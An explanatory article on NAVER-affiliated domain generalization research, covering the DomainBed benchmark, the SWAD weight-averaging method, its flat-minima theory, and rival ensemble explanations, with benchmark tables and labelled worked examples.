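# NAVER AI Lab's work on domain generalization: SWAD, MIRO and robustness to distribution shift

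## The problem, the DomainBed benchmark and the researchers

Domain generalization is the problem of training a machine learning model on several kinds of data so that it also works on a kind that was missing from training. Each kind of data is called a domain. Photographs can be one domain and sketches another, and the pictures from a single wildlife camera can also be a domain. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that name what a picture shows. A model's accuracy often falls under distribution shift, when the data it is used on differ from its training data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, mention driving systems that perform poorly in unfamiliar light and weather, and medical systems that work at the hospital that supplied their training data but not at others.

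SWAD (2021) and MIRO (2022) are two methods for this problem. SWAD averages a network's weights over a stretch of training, and MIRO keeps a network's internal features close to those of a pre-trained model. Both come from a group of Korean researchers, some of them at NAVER AI Lab, part of the internet company NAVER.

The PACS dataset illustrates how researchers measure success. It has 9,991 pictures in seven classes, including dogs and horses, and four domains: photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch. An experimenter trains a network on three of the domains, say photos, paintings and cartoons, and tests it on the sketches. The share of correct answers on the sketches is the out-of-domain accuracy. The experimenter repeats the training and testing with each of the other domains left out, and averages the four results.

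With ordinary training, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz got 97.2% accuracy on photos, 84.7% on paintings, 80.8% on cartoons and 79.3% on sketches, an average of 85.5%. In *SWAD*, Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of the shift by also testing on pictures held back from the training domains. Ordinary training scored 96.6% on those and 85.3% on the left-out domain, so accuracy falls by about eleven percentage points (pp) when the style of picture changes and the seven classes stay the same.

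This ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization, or ERM. The experimenter pools the labelled pictures from all training domains and adjusts the network's weights, the millions of numbers that fix its behaviour, to make the average loss as small as possible. The loss ℓ is a penalty for a wrong or unsure answer. For n pictures xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ and a network f, the quantity to minimize is

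(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The formula doesn't refer to domains. The name "empirical risk minimization" is somewhat imprecise, since the rival methods also minimize an empirical risk, usually with something added. Cha, Lee and colleagues (2022) acknowledge this in a footnote to the MIRO paper, *Domain Generalization by Mutual-Information Regularization with Pre-trained Models*, but follow the common usage.

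In a neighbouring problem, domain adaptation, the experimenter at least has unlabelled pictures from the test domain. Domain generalization provides none, so a method has to assume that something stays constant from one domain to the next. The rival methods make different assumptions about what that is. CORAL, a method from 2016, pushes the network towards features (its internal numerical description of a picture) with the same mean and covariance in every training domain. Invariant risk minimization looks for features on which the same linear classifier is the best choice in every domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that nobody can check such assumptions in advance, including ERM's assumption that training and test data follow the same distribution.

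### DomainBed

By 2020 there were dozens of these methods and no good way to compare them. Researchers used different datasets and networks of different sizes. Some did not explain how they had chosen their settings, so they may have used the test domain to do it. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) also describes a field without a common protocol. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, then at Facebook AI Research, built DomainBed to supply one. It is a test suite with shared code, seven datasets, fourteen algorithms (including ERM) and fixed rules for tuning.

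Two of the seven datasets consist of handwritten digits with artificial colours or rotations. The SWAD and MIRO papers use only the other five, whose domains were not designed by experimenters. The last two columns give the out-of-domain accuracy, in percent, that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reported for ERM and CORAL.

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Domains | ERM | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 9,991 | 7 | photo, art painting, cartoon, sketch | 85.5 | 86.2 |
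| VLCS | 10,729 | 5 | four older photo collections | 77.5 | 78.8 |
| OfficeHome | 15,588 | 65 | art, clipart, product, real | 66.5 | 68.7 |
| TerraIncognita | 24,788 | 10 | camera traps at four sites | 46.1 | 47.6 |
| DomainNet | 586,575 | 345 | clipart, infograph, painting, quickdraw, real, sketch | 40.9 | 41.5 |
| Average | | | | 63.3 | 64.5 |

The five datasets have 22 target domains in total, four in each of the first four datasets and six in DomainNet. The headline average gives every dataset the same weight, so DomainNet, with nine tenths of the images, counts for a fifth of the score. An average can also hide large differences between domains. On DomainNet, CORAL gets 59.8% on real photographs and 13.4% on quickdraw, according to the MIRO paper.

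Every run on these five datasets starts from a ResNet-50, a standard image network of about 23 million weights, already trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled pictures in a thousand classes. The experimenter replaces the network's last layer and trains the whole network further on the training domains. ImageNet consists largely of photographs, so photos are not entirely new to the network even when they are the left-out domain of PACS. This is probably part of the reason why 97.2% is so far above the other three scores. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that, among networks pre-trained on ImageNet, accuracy on ImageNet is the main influence on domain generalization. Going from a smaller ResNet-18 to the ResNet-50 raised accuracy by 3.7 points in their tests, more than any specialised algorithm did.

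The tuning rules keep the test domain out of the choice of settings. For each algorithm and each test domain, the code draws 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate. It trains on 80% of the pictures from each training domain and keeps the combination that does best on the remaining 20%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran everything three times with fresh random choices, training 58,000 networks in total. When they instead chose settings using pictures from the test domain, which they do not accept as a valid way to benchmark, ERM's average over all seven datasets rose from 66.6% to 68.7%. Two points is a lot in this field, and an author who tuned on the test domain without saying so could have credited the gain to a new algorithm.

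Under equal conditions, no algorithm beat ERM by more than one point on the seven-dataset average, and none of the differences was statistically significant. CORAL scored highest, with 67.5% to ERM's 66.6%. Its lead is slightly larger, 1.2 pp, on the five datasets in the table, because nearly all methods score the same on the digit datasets, which shrinks the differences in the seven-dataset average. Nine of the thirteen other algorithms fall below ERM on those five. This seems odd, since many of them become ERM when the tuner sets their extra term to zero, so they should at least tie. Apparently the tuner missed that setting because 20 random draws were too few or because held-out images from the training domains were too poor a guide.

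In the first version of the paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) suspected that plain ERM did so well because of the larger network, heavy data augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes to the training pictures) and careful tuning. Earlier papers had often compared their methods with a weaker baseline. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz cautioned that their finding was limited to this setting and these datasets, and that a better implementation of some rival method might still win. They also doubted that the datasets were realistic, because anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would label a few cartoons. Different hospitals or cities, they thought, would make a more realistic test.

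The ERM baseline has also risen from 63.3%. Cha and colleagues found that DomainBed's 5,000 training steps were too few for DomainNet. With 15,000 steps, ERM rose there from 40.9% to 44.0%, and their own ERM runs average 64.2% over the five datasets. A method's gain over ERM therefore differs by 0.9 pp depending on which baseline is used. *ERM++* (2023) reported a much larger improvement, of over 5% on five datasets, from better use of the training data, better selection of the model's parameters and regularization of the weights. But in 2021 the baseline to beat was 63.3%, and the best of DomainBed's specialised methods had reached 64.5%.

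### Flat and sharp minima

SWAD changes how ERM searches for weights but keeps the formula. Its argument relies on the idea of a loss landscape, in which each point is a possible setting of the network's weights and the height is the average loss on the training data. Training moves downhill from the starting point. The real landscape has about 23 million dimensions, but a picture of hills and valleys is adequate here. A minimum is the bottom of a valley. The landscape has many valleys of about the same depth, and ERM does not distinguish between them.

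A flat minimum lies in a wide valley: change the weights a little and the loss stays low. A sharp minimum lies in a narrow ravine, where the same small change sends the loss up steeply. Suppose the network had a single weight w. The losses w² and 100w² both have their minimum at w = 0, with a loss of zero. Move w by 0.1, and the loss rises to 0.01 on the flat curve and to 1 on the sharp one. For a real network with weights θ, Cha and colleagues look at the worst loss anywhere within a distance γ of θ:

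max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ γ of L(θ + Δ)

where L is the average training loss and Δ is a change to the weights. At a flat minimum this is hardly more than L(θ) itself. At a sharp one it is much more.

A network at the bottom of a ravine also has a low loss, but the landscape depends on the data, so new data produce a somewhat different landscape over the same weights. If the valleys shift a little, weights in the middle of a wide valley still have a low loss, while weights in a ravine end up partway up its wall. Earlier researchers had made this argument for ordinary training and test sets. Cha and colleagues conjectured that flatness should help even more across domains, because the two landscapes differ more there.

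This picture is attractive and popular. In 2025, researchers at UNIST, a South Korean university, described flat minima as "known to enhance generalization and robustness in supervised learning" in an abstract published by the UNIST News Center. But the picture assumes that a change of domain mostly shifts the valleys sideways. If going from photos to sketches puts a hill where the valley was, a wide valley floor helps little.

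### The researchers

Junbum Cha, Sanghyuk Chun, Kyungjae Lee and Sungrae Park co-wrote both papers. SWAD lists Chun at NAVER AI Lab and Cha at Kakao Brain, the AI research arm of NAVER's domestic rival Kakao. It lists Kyungjae Lee at Chung-Ang University and Sungrae Park at Upstage, a Korean AI company. Han-Cheol Cho and Seunghyun Park of NAVER Clova, NAVER's AI division, and Yunsung Lee of Korea University also co-wrote SWAD. According to a footnote, Cha and Sungrae Park did part of the work while at NAVER Clova, and the experiments ran on both NAVER and Kakao Brain computing platforms. Chun was the only MIRO author at NAVER, and Kakao Brain hosts MIRO's code.

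The description "NAVER AI Lab's work" is therefore only partly accurate. It is reasonable for SWAD, where three of the seven authors were at NAVER and two more had worked on the project there. For MIRO, only one of the four authors was at NAVER. Chun links the lab to this line of research and had previously worked on the reliability of image classifiers.

An earlier project, *CutMix* (Yun, Han and colleagues, 2019), introduced a form of data augmentation that cuts a rectangle out of one training picture, fills it with a patch from another, and mixes the labels in proportion to the area, so a picture that is 60% dog and 40% cat gets the label "dog 0.6, cat 0.4". This raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.3% to 78.6%, and the paper also reported better robustness to corrupted images. But when the SWAD team tried CutMix on PACS, accuracy rose by 1.0 pp on the training domains and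 fell by 1.5 pp on the left-out domain. This is hard to reconcile with Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's suggestion that better accuracy on familiar data is the dominant factor behind better accuracy on unfamiliar data.

The other project, ReBias, aims to stop networks from relying on shortcuts. In *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations*, Bahng, Chun and colleagues (2019) note that many photos of frogs show a swamp, so a network can identify most frogs by recognising swamps. They build a second model that can learn little except the shortcut, such as a network that sees only small patches and so has to rely on texture. They then train the main network to classify correctly while keeping its outputs statistically independent of the second model's. On artificial two-dimensional data where the shortcut no longer worked, a plain network scored 55% and one trained this way scored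 89%.

Bahng and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of distribution shift. In the first, the surroundings are new, as when a model trained on frogs and birds in the wild is tested on frogs and birds indoors. In the second, the surroundings are familiar but paired with different animals, so the frog appears against the sky and the bird in the swamp. Other researchers call a shift to new inputs diversity shift, and a change in the relation between inputs and labels correlation shift. ReBias addresses correlation shift. Of DomainBed's seven datasets, only the coloured digits have correlation shift by design, and the SWAD and MIRO papers leave out that dataset and one other. Success on the remaining five is therefore mainly evidence about diversity shift.

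Chun's undated homepage gives the job title of lead research scientist at NAVER AI Lab. It lists all four projects under "machine learning reliability" and presents SWAD and MIRO as answers to "significant distribution shifts". NAVER AI Lab's own publication list goes back only to 2023, so it includes neither paper. The most closely related papers on the list, Lipsum-FT and Model Stock from 2024 and DaWin from 2025, are about fine-tuning large pre-trained models without losing their robustness, or about combining the weights of several models. None of the 16 papers listed for 2026 has domain generalization or distribution shift in its title; half are about how people use chatbots and similar tools, and most of the rest are about image and video models. The lab still publishes on safety, but the example Shin (2026) chose for the Korean business daily Edaily was a method for finding prompts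 that make language models misbehave.

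## SWAD: averaging weights at every training step

SWAD modifies an older method, stochastic weight averaging (SWA), which Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*. A network learns in small steps, or iterations. At each one the computer takes a random batch of training pictures, works out which change to the weights would lower the loss on that batch, and moves the weights slightly in that direction. Because every batch is different, the weights keep moving around even when the loss has almost stopped falling. SWA takes K snapshots of the weights from this late phase, θ₁ to θ_K, and uses their mean as a single network:

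θ_SWA = (1/K) Σₖ θₖ

Averaging weights along a training run goes back to Ruppert in 1988 and Polyak in 1990, according to Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping in *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025). *A Short Survey of Averaging Techniques in Stochastic Gradient Methods* (2026) describes SWA as a particularly influential version in deep learning.

Izmailov and colleagues usually trained a network normally for about three quarters of the planned training time. They then kept the learning rate (the size of the steps) constant or varied it in cycles, and took one snapshot per cycle or per epoch, a full pass through the training data. In their plots of the loss landscape, the snapshots lay around the edge of a low-loss region and their mean lay nearer its centre. When they trained a network from scratch with a fixed learning rate on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, the individual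 snapshots classified about 65% of pictures correctly and the averaged network 81.7%. The gain over normal, finished training was much smaller. Ten epochs of SWA raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.15% to 76.97%.

Izmailov and colleagues connected these gains with flatness. When they moved the weights in ten random directions, they had to go much farther from the SWA network than from a normally trained one to raise the error by the same amount. They also showed, without relying on flatness, that SWA behaves much like an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions are averaged. If the snapshots lie within a small distance Δ of their mean, the results of averaging the weights and averaging the predictions differ only by an amount of order Δ². In one test, the SWA network and the ensemble chose the same label for 95.3% of the images, while successive snapshots agreed on at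 most 87.3%.

*Domain Generalization Needs Stochastic Weight Averaging for Robustness on Domain Shifts* (Cha, 2021), the first version of the SWAD paper, applied plain SWA to domain generalization in February 2021. It argued that ERM reaches a loss valley shared by several training domains, and that the centre of the valley generalizes better. In the final version, from November, plain SWA was a baseline, and Cha and colleagues found two faults in it. It takes too few snapshots to locate the middle of a region with about 23 million dimensions, and it takes them too late. Because most of the DomainBed datasets are small and the network is already pre-trained, it soon starts to overfit, learning peculiarities of the training pictures that don't carry over to others. Snapshots from the end of the run may all come from this overfitted phase.

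### How SWAD chooses what to average

SWAD stands for "stochastic weight averaging densely". It averages the weights from every iteration, but only within a range chosen using the validation loss, which is measured on the held-back 20% of images from the training domains. Cha and colleagues checked this loss every 100 iterations on PACS, OfficeHome and TerraIncognita, every 50 on VLCS and every 500 on DomainNet.

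Averaging starts at the first check whose loss is no higher than the loss at each of the next two (an "optimum patience" of 3, counting the starting check). The loss at that starting check, multiplied by a tolerance of 1.2 or 1.3, becomes a threshold. When the loss has stayed above the threshold for six checks in a row (the "overfit patience"), training stops and the average ends just before those six. Otherwise, the average runs to the last iteration.

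The losses in this example are invented. The tolerance is 1.3, with a check every 100 iterations.

| Iterations | Validation losses | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 200, 300 | 0.34, 0.28 | The loss is still falling. |
| 400, 500, 600 | 0.25, 0.27, 0.26 | Neither later check beats 0.25, so the start is iteration 400. The threshold is 1.3 × 0.25 = 0.325. |
| 700, 800 | 0.24, 0.29 | Both losses are below the threshold. The start stays at 400, although 0.24 is lower. |
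| 900, 1,000 | 0.33, 0.31 | One loss is above the threshold, but the next is below it, so the count returns to zero. |
| 1,100 to 1,600 | 0.34, 0.33, 0.35, 0.36, 0.36, 0.38 | Six losses in a row are above the threshold, so the end is iteration 1,000. |

With a start at t_s = 400 and an end at t_e = 1,000, the final network is the plain mean of 601 sets of weights:

θ_SWAD = 1/(t_e − t_s + 1) · Σ θₜ, summed from t = t_s to t = t_e

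The SWA baseline in the paper collects ten sets of weights from the last 20% of training. In a run of 5,000 iterations, all ten would come after iteration 4,000, long after overfitting began in this example.

The paper's main text and appendix define the threshold slightly differently. In the main text, the threshold is the tolerance times the loss at the start, while in the appendix's pseudo-code it is the tolerance times the mean of the three losses used to choose the start. In the example, the pseudo-code would give a threshold of 1.3 × 0.26 = 0.338. The loss of 0.33 at iteration 1,200 would be below this threshold, so averaging would continue at least that far.

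Cha and colleagues chose the two patience values on PACS and reused them for the other datasets. They chose the tolerance separately for each dataset, using 1.2 for VLCS and 1.3 for the other four. The learning rate stays constant. They estimate that the extra validation checks make training take 1.07 to 1.27 times as long as ERM. The result is a single ordinary network, so running it takes no extra compute.

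### The theorem

The argument for flat minima rests on an upper limit for the loss on the unseen domain. Suppose there are I training domains D₁ to D_I with n pictures each, a target domain T, and a loss that always lies between 0 and 1. Theorem 1, in the form that Cha and colleagues prove in the appendix, holds for any weights θ with probability at least 1 − δ:

E_T(θ) ≤ Ê^γ(θ) + (1/2I) Σᵢ Div(Dᵢ, T) + C

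C = maxₖ √[ (vₖ(ln(In/vₖ) + 1) + ln(N/δ)) / 2In ]

The left side is the expected loss on the target domain. Ê^γ(θ) is the highest average training loss within a distance γ of θ. This quantity distinguishes flat minima from sharp ones.

Div(Dᵢ, T) measures how far a training domain is from the target. It is twice the largest difference between the two domains in the probability of any one set of pictures. It ranges from 0, when every set has the same probability in both domains, to 2, when some set has probability 0 in one domain and 1 in the other.

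C is a confidence term that allows for having only I × n training pictures. To derive it, Cha and colleagues cover the space of possible weights with N small balls of radius γ/2. N is (diameter of the weight space / γ)^d, rounded up, where d is the number of weights. vₖ is the VC dimension of the k-th ball, a standard measure of how many different labellings its networks can produce.

This bound gives a reason to seek flat minima. The divergence depends only on the data, and C depends on the number of images, the kind of network and the choice of γ. Training can therefore lower only the worst nearby loss, which is low when the loss at θ is low and the loss changes little around θ. Theorem 2 applies the same reasoning to the weights that minimize this worst nearby loss, and bounds how far their target loss can exceed the lowest achievable target loss. The bound is the gap between their worst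 nearby training loss and the lowest training loss anywhere, plus divergence and confidence terms.

The theorem can guide training, but its bound is too loose to be useful as a number. For domains as distinct as photos and sketches, the set "all sketches" has a probability of about 0 in one and 1 in the other. The divergence term alone is then about 1, the largest possible loss, so the inequality holds whether the weights are good or bad. C is even larger. With the roughly 6,000 training pictures in PACS, C would be at least 66 even if the weight space were only ten times as wide as γ.

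Cha and colleagues acknowledge part of this, noting that C grows without limit as γ approaches zero. They also call SWAD a heuristic. The algorithm neither computes nor minimizes the worst nearby loss, and there is no proof that the averaged weights will be at a flat minimum, so their flatness has to be measured.

### The flatness measurement

They measured it on PACS. For each trained network they drew 100 random sets of weights at a distance γ from the solution θ, and calculated how much the loss rose on average:

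F_γ(θ) = average of L(θ′) − L(θ) over random θ′ at distance γ

They repeated this for a range of distances. SWAD found the flattest solutions, followed by SWA, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM, which trains for flatness directly) and ERM. In the appendix, they note that the four methods rank in the same order for average accuracy on DomainBed, and take this as further evidence that flatness helps.

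The four methods fall in the same order, which is suggestive but limited evidence. The measurement also uses the average rise in the loss, whereas the theorem is about the worst rise, and the two can differ greatly in a space with millions of dimensions. Izmailov and colleagues found that a normally trained network can be very close to a steep rise in the loss that none of their ten random directions revealed. So the measurement supports the claim that averaging leads to solutions that are flatter in a typical direction, which is weaker than the theorem's condition.

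### Results on DomainBed

The table shows out-of-domain accuracy in percent. "Best rival" is the highest earlier result that Cha and colleagues list for each dataset, whichever method achieved it. The SWA column shows results for the version with a constant learning rate.

| Dataset | ERM, published | ERM, re-run | Best rival | SWA | SWAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.5 | 84.2 | 86.6 | 86.9 | 88.1 |
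| VLCS | 77.5 | 77.3 | 78.8 | 76.6 | 79.1 |
| OfficeHome | 66.5 | 67.6 | 68.7 | 69.3 | 70.6 |
| TerraIncognita | 46.1 | 47.8 | 48.6 | 49.2 | 50.0 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 | 44.0 | 43.6 | 45.9 | 46.5 |
| Average | 63.3 | 64.2 | 65.3 | 65.6 | 66.9 |

SWAD's average of 66.9% is a gain of 3.6 pp, 2.7 pp or 1.6 pp, depending on the comparison. The largest figure is the distance from the ERM score that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz published. The middle one uses the SWAD team's own ERM runs, and is the fairest estimate of what SWAD adds to ordinary training. The smallest, which the abstract reports, is the distance from a composite of the best rival on each dataset. No single method had reached 65.3%, so this is a demanding comparison. (The paper's running text gives the gain on PACS as 2.6 pp. That matches the distance from published ERM; the distance from the best rival is 1.5 pp.)

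When the team re-ran ERM, they replaced DomainBed's random search for settings with a smaller grid, which cut the number of training runs per method from about 4,142 to 396. They also trained ERM for longer on DomainNet (15,000 iterations), which put it above the best rival method there. Longer training therefore accounts for much of SWAD's 5.6 pp lead over published ERM on DomainNet, and the lead is 2.5 pp when ERM trains for the same number of iterations.

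The gains also vary within datasets. On PACS, SWAD beats the re-run ERM by 6.3 pp on cartoons and 5.9 pp on sketches, but scores 97.3% on photos, compared with ERM's 97.4%. On the LabelMe collection in VLCS, it scores 1.4 pp lower than ERM. Accuracy on DomainNet's quickdraw pictures rises from 13.9% to 16.1% but remains low.

Outside researchers have obtained higher scores with SWAD than the original paper reported. Berezovskiy and Morozov (2023), in *Weight Averaging Improves Knowledge Distillation under Domain Shift*, used the standard SWAD settings on a ResNet-50 and got 89.4% on PACS and 73.0% on OfficeHome. They attribute the difference to newer pre-trained weights. On OfficeHome, the difference is 2.4 pp, nearly as much as the 3.0 pp that SWAD adds to ERM.

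### How much the dense averaging and the stopping rules add

Plain SWA achieves most of the improvement over published ERM, averaging 65.6%. SWAD adds another 1.3 percentage points, the largest part from VLCS, where SWA scores 76.6%, below ERM, and SWAD scores 79.1%. This fits the complaint about late snapshots. Cha and colleagues used the most frequent checks and the stricter tolerance on VLCS, presumably because networks overfit quickly there.

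The exact start and end of averaging seem to matter less than the SWAD paper suggests. In *Ensemble of Averages*, Arpit, Wang and colleagues (2021) started averaging close to the beginning of training and kept going. *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) notes that both methods average weights from a single run but select them differently. Arpit and colleagues measured the validation accuracy of the averaged network, not the one still in training, and kept the best average. Their method scored 66.5% on the five datasets, 0.4 pp less than SWAD, without SWAD's three extra settings or its more frequent validation checks (two to six times as many as usual).

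Berezovskiy and Morozov found even less difference when they trained a small network to imitate a larger one's predictions. Averaging everything after the first 10% of training gave 86.6% on PACS, against 86.7% with SWAD's rules, and 66.7% against 66.6% on OfficeHome. SWAD often stopped averaging near the end of training in that setting, so the two methods averaged much the same weights. Avoiding the late, overfitted phase is probably worthwhile on a dataset like VLCS, but elsewhere most of the benefit appears to come from averaging many weights.

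Some of the benefit may also have little to do with new domains. Ajroldi and colleagues tested averaging on seven large tasks, including translation and speech recognition, and found that it acts much like lowering the learning rate towards the end of training. When the learning rate already fell this way, averaging improved the final scores only slightly. SWAD keeps the learning rate constant, so a falling rate might have provided part of the same gain.

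### SWAD with other methods

SWAD doesn't change the loss function, so researchers can combine it with methods that do. CORAL, which aligns features across the training domains, scores 64.5% by itself and 67.3% with SWAD. Its lead over ERM shrinks from 1.2 pp, measured against the published ERM result, to 0.4 pp when both use SWAD.

*Domain Generalisation via Domain Adaptation* (2023) contains a similar result. It tests FACT, a method that mixes the Fourier amplitudes of images (roughly, their style) while keeping their shapes, and adds a second network as a teacher. SWAD raised FACT's average score from 63.5% to 66.8%, and raised a version without the teacher from 62.7% to the same 66.8%. ERM with SWAD gets 66.9%, so neither the Fourier mixing nor the teacher improved the average once SWAD was used. The paper's own method, which generates difficult artificial styles during training, reached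 68.0%. That method includes SWAD, though, and without it the score on PACS fell from 89.3% to 85.0%, close to plain ERM. Since 2021, a paper that uses SWAD and reports a gain over ERM has needed to show how much of the gain came from SWAD.

### Tests of what kind of improvement it is

Cha and colleagues wanted to rule out that SWAD was merely a better way to train on familiar data. They compared it on PACS with general-purpose techniques, including CutMix, which had raised accuracy on the training domains and lowered it on the left-out one. SWAD raised both, from 96.6% to 97.7% on the training domains and from 85.3% to 87.1% on the left-out domain. (These runs set aside more of the data for testing, so the scores differ from those in the main table.)

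These results don't show that SWAD's gain is specific to unfamiliar data, and a test by Arpit and colleagues suggests that weight averaging helps generally. They pooled all domains of a dataset, so that training and test pictures came from the same domains, and compared ERM with and without their moving average. Averaging raised accuracy from 94.4% to 96.8% on PACS and from 77.1% to 83.6% on OfficeHome. The gain of 6.5 percentage points on OfficeHome is larger than the method's 4.0-point gain on left-out domains of that dataset. On PACS, the gain was smaller on familiar domains (2.4 points) than on left-out ones (3.1 points). The OfficeHome result doesn't fit the conjecture that flatness should help more across domains than within them.

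For their last experiments, Cha and colleagues moved from DomainBed to ImageNet. They trained a ResNet-50 for 90 epochs and tested it on ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and simulated weather to the pictures, and ImageNet-R, which shows ImageNet classes in forms such as paintings, cartoons, sculptures and toys. SWAD did better than both ordinary training and SWA on each. However, these runs did not use the start and end rules, and instead averaged the weights from every iteration in the last 20% of training. The results are therefore evidence for dense averaging, on a dataset large enough that overfitting is less of a worry.

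## Whether flat minima explain SWAD's gains

Averaging weights raises out-of-domain accuracy, but researchers disagree about why. Cha and colleagues credit flat minima. The main rival explanation is that an averaged network behaves like an ensemble, in which the errors of several networks partly cancel out.

### The case for flatness

Theorem 1 gives a reason to expect flat minima to help, but its bound is too loose to show that they do. The SWAD paper's loss plots are more persuasive. Cha and colleagues took the weights from iterations 2,500, 3,500 and 4,500 of a training run on PACS and plotted the loss on the plane through these three points, once for the training domains and once for the left-out domain. For the training domains, the three points lay near the edge of a flat region and their mean lay near its centre. The mean was also near the centre of the low-loss region for the left-out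 domain. The low-loss region therefore seems to stay in roughly the same place when the domain changes, as the flatness argument requires.

Still, a plane shows only two of about 23 million dimensions. The loss at the mean would also be low if averaging worked for a different reason.

*Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness* (2024) compares the sharpness and accuracy of networks trained on DomainBed's rotated digits, six for each of four training methods, including SWAD. It reports that networks at sharper minima are less accurate on the rotation angle left out of training. This supports the flatness account, but the rotated digits are one of the two artificial datasets that the SWAD paper leaves out.

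Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) allows a more direct test, because it seeks flatness without averaging anything. Each SAM step begins by moving the weights θ a fixed distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss L fastest:

θ′ = θ + ρ ∇L(θ) / ‖∇L(θ)‖

Here ∇L is the gradient, which points in the direction of steepest ascent. The method then computes the change that would lower the loss at θ′ and applies it to the original θ. Over many steps, this steers training away from points where the loss rises steeply nearby, but it takes about twice as much computation as ERM.

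SAM scored 64.5% on the five DomainBed datasets. Cha and colleagues count this as support for their theory because it is 1.2 pp above the published ERM result. But SAM beat their own ERM runs by only 0.3 pp, while SWAD beat them by 2.7 pp.

### Averaging as an ensemble

The ensemble explanation comes from *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, by Alexandre Ramé, Matthieu Kirchmeyer and colleagues, who call their method DiWA. They rely on the close match between weight averaging and ensembles that Izmailov and colleagues had shown, which lets them apply an older formula for the error of an ensemble. For M networks and a squared-error loss, the expected error on the test domain is

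bias² + (1/M) · variance + ((M − 1)/M) · covariance + a locality term

averaged over the test pictures. Imagine repeating the training many times with different random choices. The bias is the gap between the correct answer and the mean prediction of all the resulting networks. The variance measures how widely single networks scatter around that mean, and the covariance measures how far two of them err in the same direction. The locality term grows with the distance between the networks' weights, because averaging weights stops resembling an ensemble when they are far apart.

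In this invented example, the squared bias is 0.04, the variance is 0.10 and the locality term is negligible.

| Networks averaged | Covariance | Calculation | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.04 + 0.10 | 0.140 |
| 10 similar | 0.09 | 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.09 | 0.131 |
| 600 similar | 0.09 | 0.04 + 0.0002 + 0.998 × 0.09 | 0.130 |
| 10 diverse | 0.03 | 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.03 | 0.077 |

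Ten diverse networks cut the error by almost half, while 600 similar ones hardly reduce it. SWAD's snapshots all come from one training run, so they are probably quite similar. DiWA averages networks from separate runs with different settings. These runs all start from the same pre-trained weights so that the averaged network still works.

The example also suggests that averaging at every iteration should add very little. Cha and colleagues tested this by keeping SWAD's start and end rules but averaging only every hundredth set of weights. Average accuracy on PACS and VLCS fell by 0.8 percentage points. That drop is not much larger than the margins of error, but if it is real, it fits their idea that many snapshots are needed to find the middle of a valley.

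Ramé and colleagues also link bias to correlation shift and variance to diversity shift. Under correlation shift, the relation between inputs and labels changes, but all the networks have learned the same old relation. The resulting error is bias, which averaging doesn't change. Under diversity shift, the test pictures are unlike the training pictures, so training does little to determine what a network predicts for them, and separate networks disagree more. That disagreement is variance, which averaging reduces. The derivation of the link between variance and diversity shift treats the network as extremely wide and assumes that training pictures barely influence one another, so it is only a guide to real networks.

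Their experiments on OfficeHome support the role of diversity. They trained on three domains, tested on the fourth, "Art", and measured how often two networks made different mistakes. The more the mistakes differed, the more averaging improved on the individual networks. They then averaged up to 60 sets of weights, from 60 separate runs or from a single good run. The two averages performed equally well at first, but the one from separate runs gradually became better as they added more weights. But with extreme settings or differently initialized classifiers, the average could be worse than the networks that went into it.

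Across all five datasets, DiWA reached 68.0%, 1.1 pp more than SWAD. Much of this lead comes from training the last layer by itself first and starting every run from the result, rather than from diversity. Without that step, 60 runs give 67.1%, 0.2 pp above SWAD. With it, a simple moving average along one run also reaches 67.1%, up from the 66.5% that Arpit and colleagues reported. The 60 runs also use three splits of the data, so together they learn from more images than a single run does. Diversity helps on this benchmark, but the effect is under one percentage point.

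### Objections to the flatness account

Ramé and colleagues point out that the bound in Theorem 1 adds flatness and the distance between domains as separate terms. A flatter minimum therefore lowers the bound by the same amount whether the test images come from a new domain or a familiar one, so the theorem doesn't explain why averaging weights should be especially useful under distribution shift.

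It isn't clear that averaging is especially useful on new domains, since Arpit and colleagues found that it helped more on familiar domains than on new ones in OfficeHome. That result is also hard to reconcile with Ramé and colleagues' account, in which the variance, and therefore the benefit of averaging, should grow with the diversity shift.

SAM's results are harder to explain by flatness. On "Art", ERM scored 62.9%, SAM 63.5% and the moving average 65.0%. Yet SAM's solution was about as flat as the moving average's, or flatter, as measured by the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the loss's curvatures in all directions. If flatness were the whole explanation, SAM and the moving average should have scored about the same.

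This conflicts with the SWAD paper's measurement on PACS, where SWAD's solutions were flatter than SAM's. That paper measured the average rise in the loss, which is proportional to the Hessian trace for small moves, so the choice of measure may not fully explain the conflict. The teams also used different datasets and averaging methods, and Cha and colleagues tried a range of distances. SAM's solutions may therefore be as flat as a moving average's on OfficeHome but less flat than SWAD's on PACS.

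Combining SAM with averaging should help if both work through flatness. Ramé and colleagues found that the combination was flatter than either method alone but no more accurate than the moving average. Adding SAM to DiWA lowered accuracy on "Art" from 67.3% to 66.7% with 20 runs. Cha and colleagues had already found that SWAD with SAM scored 65.5%, against 66.9% for SWAD alone. They guessed that SAM makes the weights along a run less diverse, so averaging them helps less. Ramé and colleagues later found that two snapshots from a SAM run did make more similar mistakes. *Sharpness-diversity tradeoff* (2024) examines the same tradeoff in ensembles.

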